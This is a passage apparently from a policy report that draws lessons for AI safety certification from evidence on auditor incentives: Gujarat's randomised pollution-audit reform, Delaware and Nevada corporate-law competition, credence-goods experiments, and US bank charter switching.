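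The experiment covered small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned an auditor at random to each of 233 plants, while the other 240 kept hiring their own. A central pool paid the assigned auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on the auditors' accuracy in these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. An auditor could earn the top rate at a clean plant as easily as at a dirty one, so the scheme avoided the flaw of the bounties in Bova and colleagues' model.

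Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, the auditors had reported about 85% compliance, compared with 56% in the re-checks.

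The new rules cut that gap from 29 percentage points to about 5, which means roughly 80% fewer false reports of compliance. Some falsification continued at the plants with assigned auditors, where 39% of the particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones. Leniency was therefore largely a response to the terms of the job, and trying to license only honest firms would have missed much of the problem.

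### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

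This seems to be because the dirtiest plants cleaned up and the others did not. Duflo and colleagues found that the board issued a closure warning or disconnected utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour where they made a severe penalty more likely. An honest AI certifier would likewise do little for safety if nobody acted on the problems it reported.

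The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for honesty. Part of it comes from a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They argue against capping them because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. They estimate the reform's gross benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

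### Which part of the package did the work

Random assignment, pooled payment and re-checks began together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that any of the three would have worked alone. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business, even with re-checks. With higher pay but no re-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers, or handed some of it back to the plant. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old market price could not have afforded the tests.

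Two comparisons suggest that monitoring and pay for accuracy matter in their own right, though neither was randomised, so other explanations are possible. Pollution readings in the assigned auditors' reports rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the comparison group, at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. Auditors whom plants had hired in the ordinary way also reported more accurately after the colleges had re-checked one of their clients. This second result is especially relevant to AI because those auditors still depended on their clients for work.

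The Gujarat experiment had no group of plants that kept the choice of auditor while the board re-checked often and punished false reports, so defenders of choice could accept every result and still argue that the fault lay in the missing re-checks. But the experiment does rule out the idea that licensing, rotation and the threat of being struck off are enough by themselves, since Gujarat had all of these before it began.

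### What became of the reform

Gujarat adopted much of the new system in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, reports that software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed cost for the audit. 3ie, which funded the experiment, reports that academic auditors also re-check the work under the revised scheme. Neither account lists the accuracy bonus among the changes, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes random assignment and re-checks as only part of what the researchers tested.

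India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later examined 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019, in industries from textiles to oil refining. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that air readings in the audits did not match those from the board's inspections and from continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 audits estimated the plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public could not see the audit reports. The national auditor concluded that these failings defeated "the very purpose" of the scheme.

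This does not show that random assignment stopped working. The review made no comparison with the years before 2015, pollution varies from day to day, and several of the complaints concern what the board asked for and what it did with the answers. But the board was poorly equipped to supervise anyone. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20 the number of permits it had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose by only a quarter. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's posts. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the gains might fade over time, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors, and understaffing could also make them fade.

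Other Indian authorities have copied random assignment, but not always the rest of the reform. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) picks auditors at random for plants in its "orange" pollution category, but in return it exempts those plants from routine inspection, which removes one way of catching a careless auditor. National rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment and leave fees to later guidelines. However, the rules also list among auditors' duties audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company being audited. How much choice companies keep will depend on how the ministry reconciles these two provisions.

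If companies don't choose their own checker, whoever does may also have interests of their own. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that several state boards get most of their revenue from issuing permits, which gives them a reason to keep industry content.

### Letting investors choose the auditor

A government could let people who lose money when a report is false choose the auditor, instead of assigning auditors at random. Mayhew and Pike tested this in a laboratory market in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (2004). They varied who could hire and fire auditors and directly measured how often auditors gave up their independence. Auditors did so less often when investors had that power than when managers did.

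The result fits the view that certifiers serve whoever can dismiss them. Certifiers were still competing, but for investors' business, which implies that choice can support strictness if the chooser wants the truth. However, the party being checked must actually give up the power to choose. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) cautions that compulsory rotation or tendering may not make auditors more independent if managers keep substantial influence over the appointment. A state agency that appointed an AI certifier from a shortlist drawn up by the developer would have the same problem.

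AI also lacks an obvious counterpart to the investors. The people whom a misused model might injure are too scattered to hire a checker, and most do not know they are at risk. An insurer that had to pay for the damage would be a closer match, but only up to its policy limit.

A market experiment in Marshall's (2015) doctoral thesis bears on the optimists' hope that customers will reward rigour. Sellers of assets at first greatly overvalued having an independent, expert auditor, then lowered their valuations after receiving feedback. Buyers' valuations were closer to the certification's actual worth. AI developers might similarly hire a demanding certifier expecting customers to pay a premium, then find that customers pay only for the part of its work that protects them.

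### Competition when buyers cannot judge quality

Car repairs and medical treatment are credence goods: the seller knows what the customer needs, but the customer does not. Safety checks have much in common with them. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 students trade a credence good over 16 rounds, in groups of four buyers and four sellers. Each buyer was equally likely to need an expensive service, which cost the seller 6 points, or a cheap one, which cost 2. Sufficient service was worth 10 points to the buyer, and insufficient service was worth nothing. Sellers posted a price for each service, learned what the buyer needed, and then decided what to provide and what to charge. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

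The experimenters tested all 16 combinations of four market features. Under "liability", a seller could not provide insufficient service. Under "verifiability", a seller could not provide the cheap service and charge for the expensive one. With "reputation", buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and with "competition", they could compare four sellers' prices and choose. The table gives efficiency, the percentage of the possible gains from trade that each market achieved.

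| Rules on sellers | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation only | Competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| Verifiability | 16 | 30 | 34 | 46 |
| Liability | 84 | 72 | 92 | 96 |
| Both | 81 | 71 | 88 | 93 |

When sellers faced no rules, competition cut the average price paid from 7.1 to 5.4 and led many more buyers to trade, but it did not improve the service. Of the buyers who needed the expensive service, 53% received the cheap one without competition and 73% with it. That difference could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that quality stayed as bad as before. These buyers wanted good service and lost money without it. A developer that wants a quick certificate would put even less pressure on certifiers to be thorough.

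Reputation also had little effect, partly because a buyer who needed only the cheap service could never catch a dishonest seller. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which all cheating was discovered and both reputation and competition had large effects. The comparison supports the conclusion from Strausz's model that reputation disciplines a certifier only to the extent that people discover its mistakes. Even in the market with no rules, reputation or competition, though, 27% of sellers provided the right service in every round.

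Liability made by far the largest difference, and competition worked well alongside it. When buyers could choose among liable sellers, the average price paid fell from 7.8 to 5.4, and efficiency stayed near or above 90%. This is roughly what Hadfield and Clark predict for competition above a minimum standard. But in the laboratory, the game's rules enforced liability every time. Real courts have to find out what happened, often years later, and Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose where outcomes are difficult to prove. The result is evidence for combining competition with a minimum standard that certifiers cannot evade, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a threat of lawsuits.

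### Applying the results to AI developers

Anthropic's proposal to assign evaluators to developers at random resembles the Gujarat reform, but random assignment would be weaker in an industry with so few clients. Gujarat had 473 plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. If three evaluators shared the frontier developers and an agency drew lots every year, each evaluator would have a one in three chance of checking any given developer the next year. It could expect to check the same client again soon, and the client could meanwhile offer it consulting work or hire its staff. Assignments might also need to be longer. Duflo and colleagues suggest this where an auditor must first spend time learning a client's affairs, as an evaluator would with a developer's unfamiliar systems.

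The re-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe within days. A government laboratory could do something similar by repeating an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model. This would expose an evaluator that had skipped tests or made up results, apparently the main abuse in Gujarat, without waiting for a disaster. It could not show whether a model that passes those tests is safe, because nobody has an independent measure of the risk of a rare catastrophe to compare the results with.

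That gap makes it harder to pay evaluators by accuracy. The Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors for agreeing with the re-checkers, which made sense because both used the same standard procedure and it was sound. A similar bonus in AI would reward evaluators for sharing the re-checkers' blind spots, and could lower an evaluator's pay for finding a danger that the re-checkers' method had missed.

Random assignment at a flat fee also removes the commercial reward for inventing a better test. This did no harm in Gujarat, where auditors only needed to carry out known measurements honestly. But Ball and Fathom want competition mainly because they think good methods for checking AI do not yet exist. The experiments did not test that argument, since none of them gave certifiers a chance to develop new methods. An agency could try to keep the incentive by having evaluators compete for its approval instead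 of the developer's. It would give more assignments to evaluators that find faults others miss, provided that a second team confirms the faults.

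## Companies choosing which state's corporate law governs them

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business. That state's law then governs relations between the company's managers and its shareholders, such as when shareholders may sue a director and how far managers may resist a takeover. Rules on pollution, employment and product safety do not depend on where a company is incorporated. The state collects fees from the companies incorporated there. Best Lawyers, a legal trade publication, puts Delaware's income from these fees at more than $2.2 billion a year, over a third of the state's budget. *What Europe can learn from the law & economics of Delaware SB 21* (Pacces, 2026) reports that 68% of S&P 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware.

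The arrangement resembles the client-pays model because managers usually propose where to incorporate, and the state gets part of its revenue from their companies. Legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether the arrangement leads states to favour managers over shareholders.

### From Cary to Bebchuk

William Cary, a law professor and former head of the US securities regulator, started the dispute in 1974. He argued that Delaware's reliance on revenue from company charters had led it to favour managers, who decide where to incorporate. As a result, its rules were lax on matters from managers' fiduciary duties (the duty to put the company and its shareholders before themselves) to a parent company's treatment of its subsidiaries. Other states had to match these rules or lose companies, so Cary called the process a race to the bottom. He proposed federal minimum standards for every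 state.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the capital markets. If a lax state lets managers divert $5 million a year from a company that would otherwise earn $100 million, investors who understand this will pay about 5% less for the shares. The company raises less money from each share it sells, rivals with better charters can expand more cheaply, and a bidder can profit by buying the company and replacing its managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to choose law that investors like.

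Roberta Romano developed this argument by asking why investors would trust Delaware not to change its law once companies had moved there. Romano answered that a small state with so much revenue to lose cannot risk disappointing its companies, and that its specialised judges and large body of past rulings are hard to copy. In a later review of the field, Romano notes that other federal systems of corporate law have produced nothing like Delaware's dominance. Cary and Romano both start from Delaware's dependence on fees, but they disagree about whose wishes that dependence leads the state to follow.

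Lucian Bebchuk accepted much of Winter's reasoning but argued in *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992) that competition fails on issues where managers have a lot to gain personally, and on issues where the harm falls on people other than shareholders. For example, a rule might let a chief executive take $10 million at a cost of $12 million to a company worth $5 billion. The share price would fall by only 0.24%, so an executive who owned 1% of the shares would lose $120,000 on them while gaining $10 million. When outsiders bear the harm, the share price does not fall at all, and it may rise if the company saves money.

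Hostile takeovers are the standard example of a large personal stake, since managers often lose their jobs while shareholders usually receive a premium for their shares. Bebchuk and Ferrell, in *Federalism and Takeover Law* (1999), show that states have incentives to protect managers too much from takeovers. They point out that states gave managers more latitude to fight off bids than even the commentators most supportive of such tactics had endorsed.

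### What a Delaware charter is worth to investors

If Winter is right, good corporate law should raise share prices. Robert Daines tested this in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), using Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. He found that public companies with Delaware charters were worth significantly more than those chartered elsewhere, after adjusting for size, profitability, industry and several other differences. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which suggested that Delaware law raised value by making companies easier to sell.

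An early version of *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian, 2002) found that Delaware companies were worth 2–3% more than companies incorporated elsewhere from 1991 to 1996, but not significantly more afterwards. The published version (Subramanian, 2004) found that only small companies had shown a premium, even in the early years. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed none in any year from 1991 to 2002.

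Subramanian suggested two explanations. Court rulings in the mid-1990s may have confirmed that managers of Delaware companies could simply refuse a hostile bid, which left Delaware law little different from other states' law. Companies had also begun to pay managers more in stock, so managers who lost their jobs in a takeover could still profit from the sale.

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because companies choose where to incorporate, whereas the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random. A company that chooses Delaware may be one that planned to grow, hired good lawyers to prepare for it, and would have done well under any law. If better companies choose Delaware, the measured premium is the most that the law could be contributing, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?* (2018) explains. Daines tried to correct for this and still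 found a premium, but such corrections rest on assumptions that other researchers can dispute. The premium's disappearance is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect a change in the law or in which companies chose Delaware.

Studies using other methods have reached different conclusions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) reports that investors demand higher returns from companies incorporated outside their home state, including those in Delaware, which implies a lower valuation. It adds that local favouritism could explain part of this. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002) criticised the evidence for a Delaware premium and cited research finding that states with more antitakeover statutes attracted more companies, as Cary would predict. Eldar and Magnolfi's *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law* later found instead that most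 companies dislike antitakeover statutes and rules that shield officers from lawsuits. It used incorporation decisions from 1995 to 2013 and allowed for companies' tendency to stay where they are.

Optimists expect the market to value a strict certifier's clients more highly, and the Delaware studies are among the best attempts to measure such a premium. Small Delaware companies may have had one in the early 1990s, but Subramanian found none for large companies, which frontier AI developers resemble more closely.

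### Few states compete, but one was enough

In 2002, Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar questioned whether states were really competing for companies. They found that no state other than Delaware stood to gain meaningful tax revenue or legal business from chartering companies, and that none of the others took significant steps to attract them. They attributed this to barriers to entry and state politics. Most companies without a Delaware charter incorporate in the state where they have their headquarters. Much of the older evidence therefore compares Delaware with states that were hardly trying to attract companies, so it is weak evidence of what several determined competitors would do.

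Nevada did try to attract incorporations. In 1987, when its legislature was considering protecting directors from lawsuits, State Senator William Raggio testified that this was "essential" if Nevada was to remain a leading state for incorporation. In 2001 the state went further, exempting directors and officers from most liability to shareholders. Barzuza (2012) describes Nevada as deliberately filling a niche, profiting from a reputation for laxity that Delaware cannot easily match. This resembles Fazeli's model, in which certifiers settle at different levels of strictness. According to the law firm Allen Matkins's summary of their reply, Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein accepted that Nevada law is lax but denied that it is too lax. Policing managers through lawsuits costs money, and some companies may do better by saving it.

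Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, tested this on financial reporting. They found that companies incorporated in Nevada were 30–40% more likely than others to publish results they later had to correct. If 10 in every 100 companies elsewhere had to do so, 13 or 14 in every 100 Nevada companies would. Barzuza and Smith attribute this mainly to selection. They conclude that companies whose insiders want protection choose Nevada, and that these companies are prone to reporting failures. They also offer some evidence that companies became more likely to misreport after incorporating there, but this evidence is weaker.

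Eldar (2018), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, found no harm to the share values of companies that chose Nevada, particularly small ones. An earlier draft, Eldar (2017), cited a study by Litvak in which Nevada companies had a higher Tobin's Q than companies elsewhere, including Delaware. Selection limits these results too. A small company with few assets and no money for lawsuits may lose nothing by giving up strict law, but that tells us little about a large company whose founder wants less scrutiny.

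The two findings are compatible. Investors who know that a company is error-prone can pay less for its shares and so lose nothing on average. Barzuza and Smith's result matters more for AI certification, because people harmed by a careless developer never received a discount. It also shows how a lenient certifier could attract the most careless developers without making any of them more careless. A regulator that looked only at average results might miss the problem, since most developers and certifiers would look fine.

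If states recognise each other's AI standards, as Fathom proposes, Nevada's example matters more than Kahan and Kamar's argument. A state has little to earn from licensing AI certifiers, so few states are likely to compete for the business. But under mutual recognition, one lenient state is enough to let developers avoid stricter standards elsewhere.

### Delaware rewrites its law

In January 2024 a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, struck down a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had given Elon Musk. Musk urged companies to avoid Delaware, and Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas. The same year, in a case about the dating company Match, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that courts would fully review the fairness of any transaction in which a controlling shareholder had a conflict of interest, unless a committee of independent directors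 and a majority of the other shareholders had both approved it. A controlling shareholder is one with enough votes to dominate the board.

In February 2025, Delaware's supreme court made it easier for companies to reincorporate in other states. TripAdvisor's shareholders had approved a move to Nevada in 2023, but according to the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026), the vote passed only because Greg Maffei controlled about 43% of the votes. Few other shareholders were in favour. A Chancery judge held in 2024 that the move might have to pass a fairness review because it would protect Maffei from lawsuits. The supreme court reversed that decision and left such moves to the board's judgement.

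Less than two weeks later, legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), and the governor signed it on March 25, 2025. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) explains that a controlling shareholder's transaction now needs only one of the two approvals, unless the controller is buying out everyone else. Nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controlling shareholder. The law also makes it harder to dispute a director's independence and gives shareholders less access to the company records they need to build a case.

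Legislators had the threat of departures in mind. The law firm Potter Anderson, which defended SB 21 for the state, recalls that supporters stressed the need to protect Delaware's position and its revenue from charters. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in February 2026. It also held that the law applies retroactively, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments Adopted as SB 21* (2026). By then the court had also restored Musk's pay package, agreeing that he had breached his fiduciary duties but awarding nominal damages instead of cancelling the package.

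Within two months, Nevada went further with AB 239, which extended to controlling shareholders the protection that directors already had. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *In Nevada, Controlling Shareholders Are Off the Hook* (2026), Michal Barzuza writes that a controller's only remaining duty is to avoid pressuring a director into serious misconduct in a self-dealing transaction. Nevada's secretary of state has argued that the older protection for directors does not cover self-dealing, but Barzuza finds little support for this in the law's history or in how courts have applied it.

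Texas opened a specialised business court in September 2024. A 2025 law, SB 29, then let companies require that shareholders own 3% of the stock before they can sue managers on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of stock. According to the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative, Tesla is among the companies that have adopted the rule.

Few companies left Delaware. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DExit* (2025) counts 16 companies worth more than $250 million that left between January 2024 and June 2025, and five that moved there. Delaware had a net gain of four in the previous two years. Ten of the 16 that left had a controlling owner. The law firm Foley & Lardner finds that most companies proposing to move between January 2024 and March 2026 were founder-led or controlled technology companies. This fits Bebchuk's argument, because the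 decision-makers at such companies gain most from weak duties.

Other companies have kept coming to Delaware. Verstein's *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* reports that about 30% more corporations formed there in 2025 than in 2024, with no comparable increase elsewhere. Most of these are private companies, which provide about two thirds of the state's charter revenue. The rise began before SB 21, so the law cannot be its only cause. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) puts Delaware's share of companies going public at 77% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026, but at only 7% by value in those six months because SpaceX went public as a Texas corporation. TheCorporateCounsel.net's *DExit* (2026) cites a different count that puts the 2025 share at just under 62%.

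Delaware's legislature loosened its corporate law when 16 large companies, out of many thousands, had left or were about to leave. A private AI certifier would have far fewer clients, so it would be much more vulnerable to this kind of pressure.

ExxonMobil complicates this account because it has no controlling owner. In May 2026, 71.3% of voting shareholders approved its move from New Jersey to Texas, though both major proxy advisers, which recommend how investors should vote, had opposed it, arguing that it would make lawsuits harder. The company had been based in Texas since 1989 (Walter, 2026, *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas*). Its investors may have thought the lawsuits were not worth their cost, as Winter's followers would say, or they may have given the vote little thought.

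A company that chooses a state's corporate law also accepts the changes later governments make to it. After Texas elected a Democratic governor in November 2026, *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), a Bloomberg column in Newsday, predicted that the state's insider-friendly approach would weaken.

### How investors reacted

SB 21 was an unusual chance to test whether corporate law affects share prices, because it changed the law for every Delaware company at once and none had chosen the change. Khoo and Tallarita compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest American companies chartered elsewhere, around February 18, 2025, the first trading day after the bill was announced. They estimated how each company's shares would normally have moved that day and compared this with how they actually moved. Delaware companies did 1.4% worse on average,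 a loss of roughly $700 billion.

The losses were larger where insiders had more power. Companies in which somebody held more than 15% of the votes lost 1.5% relative to other Delaware companies. Companies with dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than other investors, lost 2.3% more than those without. Khoo and Tallarita found little or no reaction to the Match ruling, which suggests investors had not found the stricter rules especially costly.

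Economists at Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, got a different result. In *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), they compared Delaware companies in the S&P 500 with the index's other companies from the bill's introduction to its signing and found no difference, even for dual-class companies. They call their analysis simple and acknowledge that it lacks the usual controls. It also leaves out smaller companies and covers only five weeks, in which unrelated news can easily hide an effect of 1%.

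Khoo and Tallarita's study is the more careful of the two, and the pattern it finds across companies is what one would expect if investors feared insiders. But its result depends heavily on a few trading days. If other news on those days hurt the kinds of companies Delaware attracts, such as founder-led technology companies, the harm would look like an effect of the law unless the controls captured it.

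Pacces defends SB 21 as a correction to court decisions that had made useful transactions too risky. If the law had seriously weakened investor protection, Pacces argues, companies about to go public should have started avoiding Delaware. Delaware's 87% share in early 2026 fits that view, but it also fits Cary's, since the founders who choose where to incorporate might like the new law because it benefits them.

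Studies of individual moves have been less informative. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative examined 47 companies that announced a move, mostly to Texas or Nevada, and found an average reaction of −0.22%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With so few companies, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 1.1% or more, while governance changes typically have effects of 0.2% to 0.5%. The Initiative had also not yet verified many of the announcement dates.

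If Khoo and Tallarita are right, investors priced in the change, as Winter said they would, and the legislature passed it anyway. The resulting loss fell mainly on shareholders who had no say, while the controllers who could threaten to leave got a law they wanted. Winter's argument works only if investors notice bad law and the person choosing the law cares more about the share price than about the benefits of lax rules.

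### Which AI harms investors would price

Some harms from AI do fall on a developer's investors. If thieves steal an unreleased model, or a faulty system leads large customers to cancel their contracts, the developer's share price drops. Investors therefore have reason to prefer a certifier that finds such faults early. Business customers that lose money from a model's mistakes, such as a bank that uses it to process loans, can demand a lower price or a better certificate. For these harms, it is reasonable to expect competition among certifiers to raise standards if investors and customers can tell certifiers apart, although that is harder than reading a state's statutes and court rulings.

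Meta, which develops AI models, has a controlling shareholder, and according to Best Lawyers it openly discussed leaving Delaware. A founder who controls a company and wants to release a model before a rival does may accept a somewhat lower share price to get a certificate faster.

A catastrophe would mostly hurt people who own no shares in the developer. Suppose a thorough check costs a developer $50 million in fees and delay, and cuts by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The check prevents $100 million in expected damage. If the developer would have to pay for all the damage, its investors gain $50 million on average by choosing the thorough certifier. If it would pay for only a fifth, the check saves them $20 million on average but costs them $50 million. The share price would then be higher with the lenient certifier, and even investors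 who understood the situation perfectly would push the developer to choose it.

In this example, investors favour the thorough check only if the developer would bear at least half of the damage. Liability can raise its share to that level, but victims may not be able to prove what caused their injuries, and a bankrupt developer cannot pay. A legal benefit such as Ball's safe harbour, or a presumption of reasonable care, reduces the developer's share further. Harm to ordinary users falls in between. Some users can sue or switch products, but few can judge a certificate, and an injured user may not realise that the model contributed.

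## Banks choosing their supervisor

An American bank chooses its supervisor by choosing a charter, the licence that lets it operate. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A bank with a state charter answers to that state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve, if it joins the Federal Reserve System, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), if it does not. Until 2011, savings banks, known as thrifts, had their own federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). A corporate charter mostly settles what managers owe shareholders, but a bank's charter determines who inspects its loans and can order it to change course.

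A sound bank can easily change supervisors. It needs the new supervisor's approval but not the old one's, and the usual wait is 15 to 30 days, according to *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005). Rosen counted 2,298 changes of main federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003, about a third of them after mergers. Roughly one bank in nine changed at least once.

Bank supervisors in the US are public agencies, but some depend on fees from the banks they supervise, much as a private certifier would depend on its clients. The OCC and most state banking departments charge fees that rise with a bank's size, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations. When Chase Manhattan took a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget. Chase Manhattan's successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national charter in 2004, and New York's banking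 department lost 27% of its revenue.

### Who pays when a bank fails

The FDIC repays insured depositors if their bank fails, so these depositors have little reason to ask who supervises it. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans, funded by $6 million from shareholders and $94 million in insured deposits. A new line of lending has a 90% chance of earning $3 million and a 10% chance of losing $30 million, so on average it loses money. But the shareholders can lose only their $6 million, so on average they gain $2.1 million and the insurance fund loses $2.4 million. The shareholders would therefore want whichever supervisor allowed the lending.

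In a financial crisis, losses spread to other banks, to businesses that can no longer borrow, and to the taxpayers who fund rescues. Banking is therefore closer to the catastrophic risks of AI than corporate law is. But unlike AI, banking has a public insurer that must cover much of the damage and sends its own examiners into many of the banks.

Examiners rate a bank's condition from 1 (best) to 5. The rating is called CAMELS after the six things it covers, such as capital and the quality of management. Banks rated 1 or 2 count as sound. A rating of 3 or worse brings more frequent examinations, often higher fees, and possibly orders to raise capital or stop certain lending. The rating also affects what a bank pays for deposit insurance. A 2 from a lenient supervisor brings the same benefits as a 2 from a strict one, just as an AI certificate would earn the same legal benefit whichever certifier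 issued it.

### The same bank under two examiners

Comparing different supervisors' ratings is misleading if weak banks seek out lenient supervisors. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a rule that Congress adopted in 1994 to cut paperwork. The rule has state and federal supervisors take turns examining each state-chartered bank, every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 for smaller ones. A bank that chooses a state charter cannot choose which supervisor examines it next. The study covers examinations from 1996 to 2010, mostly at small banks, and only banks last rated 1 or 2 were eligible for the rotation.

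Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of upgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital, but their lending grew no more slowly. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived.

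CSBS (2012), the association of state supervisors, objected to an earlier draft, arguing that state and federal examiners consult each other throughout, so nobody can attribute a rating to one side. This objection is weak because consultation would tend to narrow the measured gap. A better objection is that a harsher rating is not necessarily the right one, since examiners exercise judgement and state examiners may know the local economy better.

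Agarwal and colleagues reply that leniency was associated with later trouble. A bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" when the gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. But a problem bank is one that examiners rate 4 or 5, so this test partly uses examiners' later opinions to confirm their earlier ones. More persuasively, states with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and failed banks' assets there sold at bigger discounts. Agarwal and colleagues accept that these correlations across states do not prove that leniency caused the losses.

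Fees probably explain less of the leniency than the client-pays model would predict. State examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, apparently to protect jobs and lending. They were also more lenient in states that spent less on training and had fewer experienced examiners. Hopes of a job in banking do not seem to explain the leniency, since states whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter. State examiners were more lenient towards larger banks, which pay more in fees, but larger banks also employ more people and are harder to understand. The study had no data on fees.

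The paper also found that states with relatively lenient examiners attracted more new banks. When the rotation began, banks that state and federal examiners had been checking together saw federal examiners only every other time. Their ratings improved compared with those of similar national banks and thrifts, which suggests that examinations became easier when the stricter federal examiners came less often.

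### What banks gain by switching

Supervisors can also be too strict. An official gets the blame when a bank fails but little credit when a new product succeeds, so it is safer to refuse. According to Calomiris (2009), banking historians have traditionally held that competition among supervisors corrects for this. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, found some support for that view. Supervisors seemed to specialise, so a bank changing its strategy could do better by moving to one that suited the new strategy. Switching also let banks escape examiners who wanted a "quiet life" and preferred simple banks because they took less work to examine.

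In the 2005 study, a bank's annual profit as a share of its assets was about 0.09 percentage points higher five years after a switch unrelated to a merger than just before it, relative to similar banks, a gain of roughly a tenth. The whole gain came from banks that switched after 1991, and switchers failed no more often than Rosen's model predicted. But the switching banks let their capital fall by about 5% relative to their assets, which left them less to absorb losses.

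However, failures were very rare in the later period. Rosen's model predicted that 0.3% of the banks that switched between 1992 and 2001 would fail within five years, and 0.17% did. There were about a thousand switches in those years, so 0.17% is one or two banks. The failure data end in 2004, so they could not show how the switchers would fare in a severe downturn.

*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende 2014) uses data up to 2012 to compare banks that switched charters with banks that didn't. Among national banks rated 3, about two thirds of those that moved to a state charter were upgraded at the next examination, compared with a third of those that stayed. Among state banks with that rating, about half of those that switched were upgraded, compared with a third of those that stayed. Supervisors are supposed to accept only sound applicants, which could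 account for the difference. Rezende therefore looked at switches that banks made because of fees. New York's fees, for example, jump when a bank's assets reach $50 million, which gives a bank just above that line a reason to leave that is unrelated to its health.

Rezende estimates that switching supervisors cut the chance of a rating of 3 or worse to almost zero, from 12% for national banks and 14% for state banks. The size of this drop is less certain than its direction, since a simpler method put the chance after a switch at 4% or 5%. Rezende attributes most of the difference between the two estimates to the form of the statistical model.

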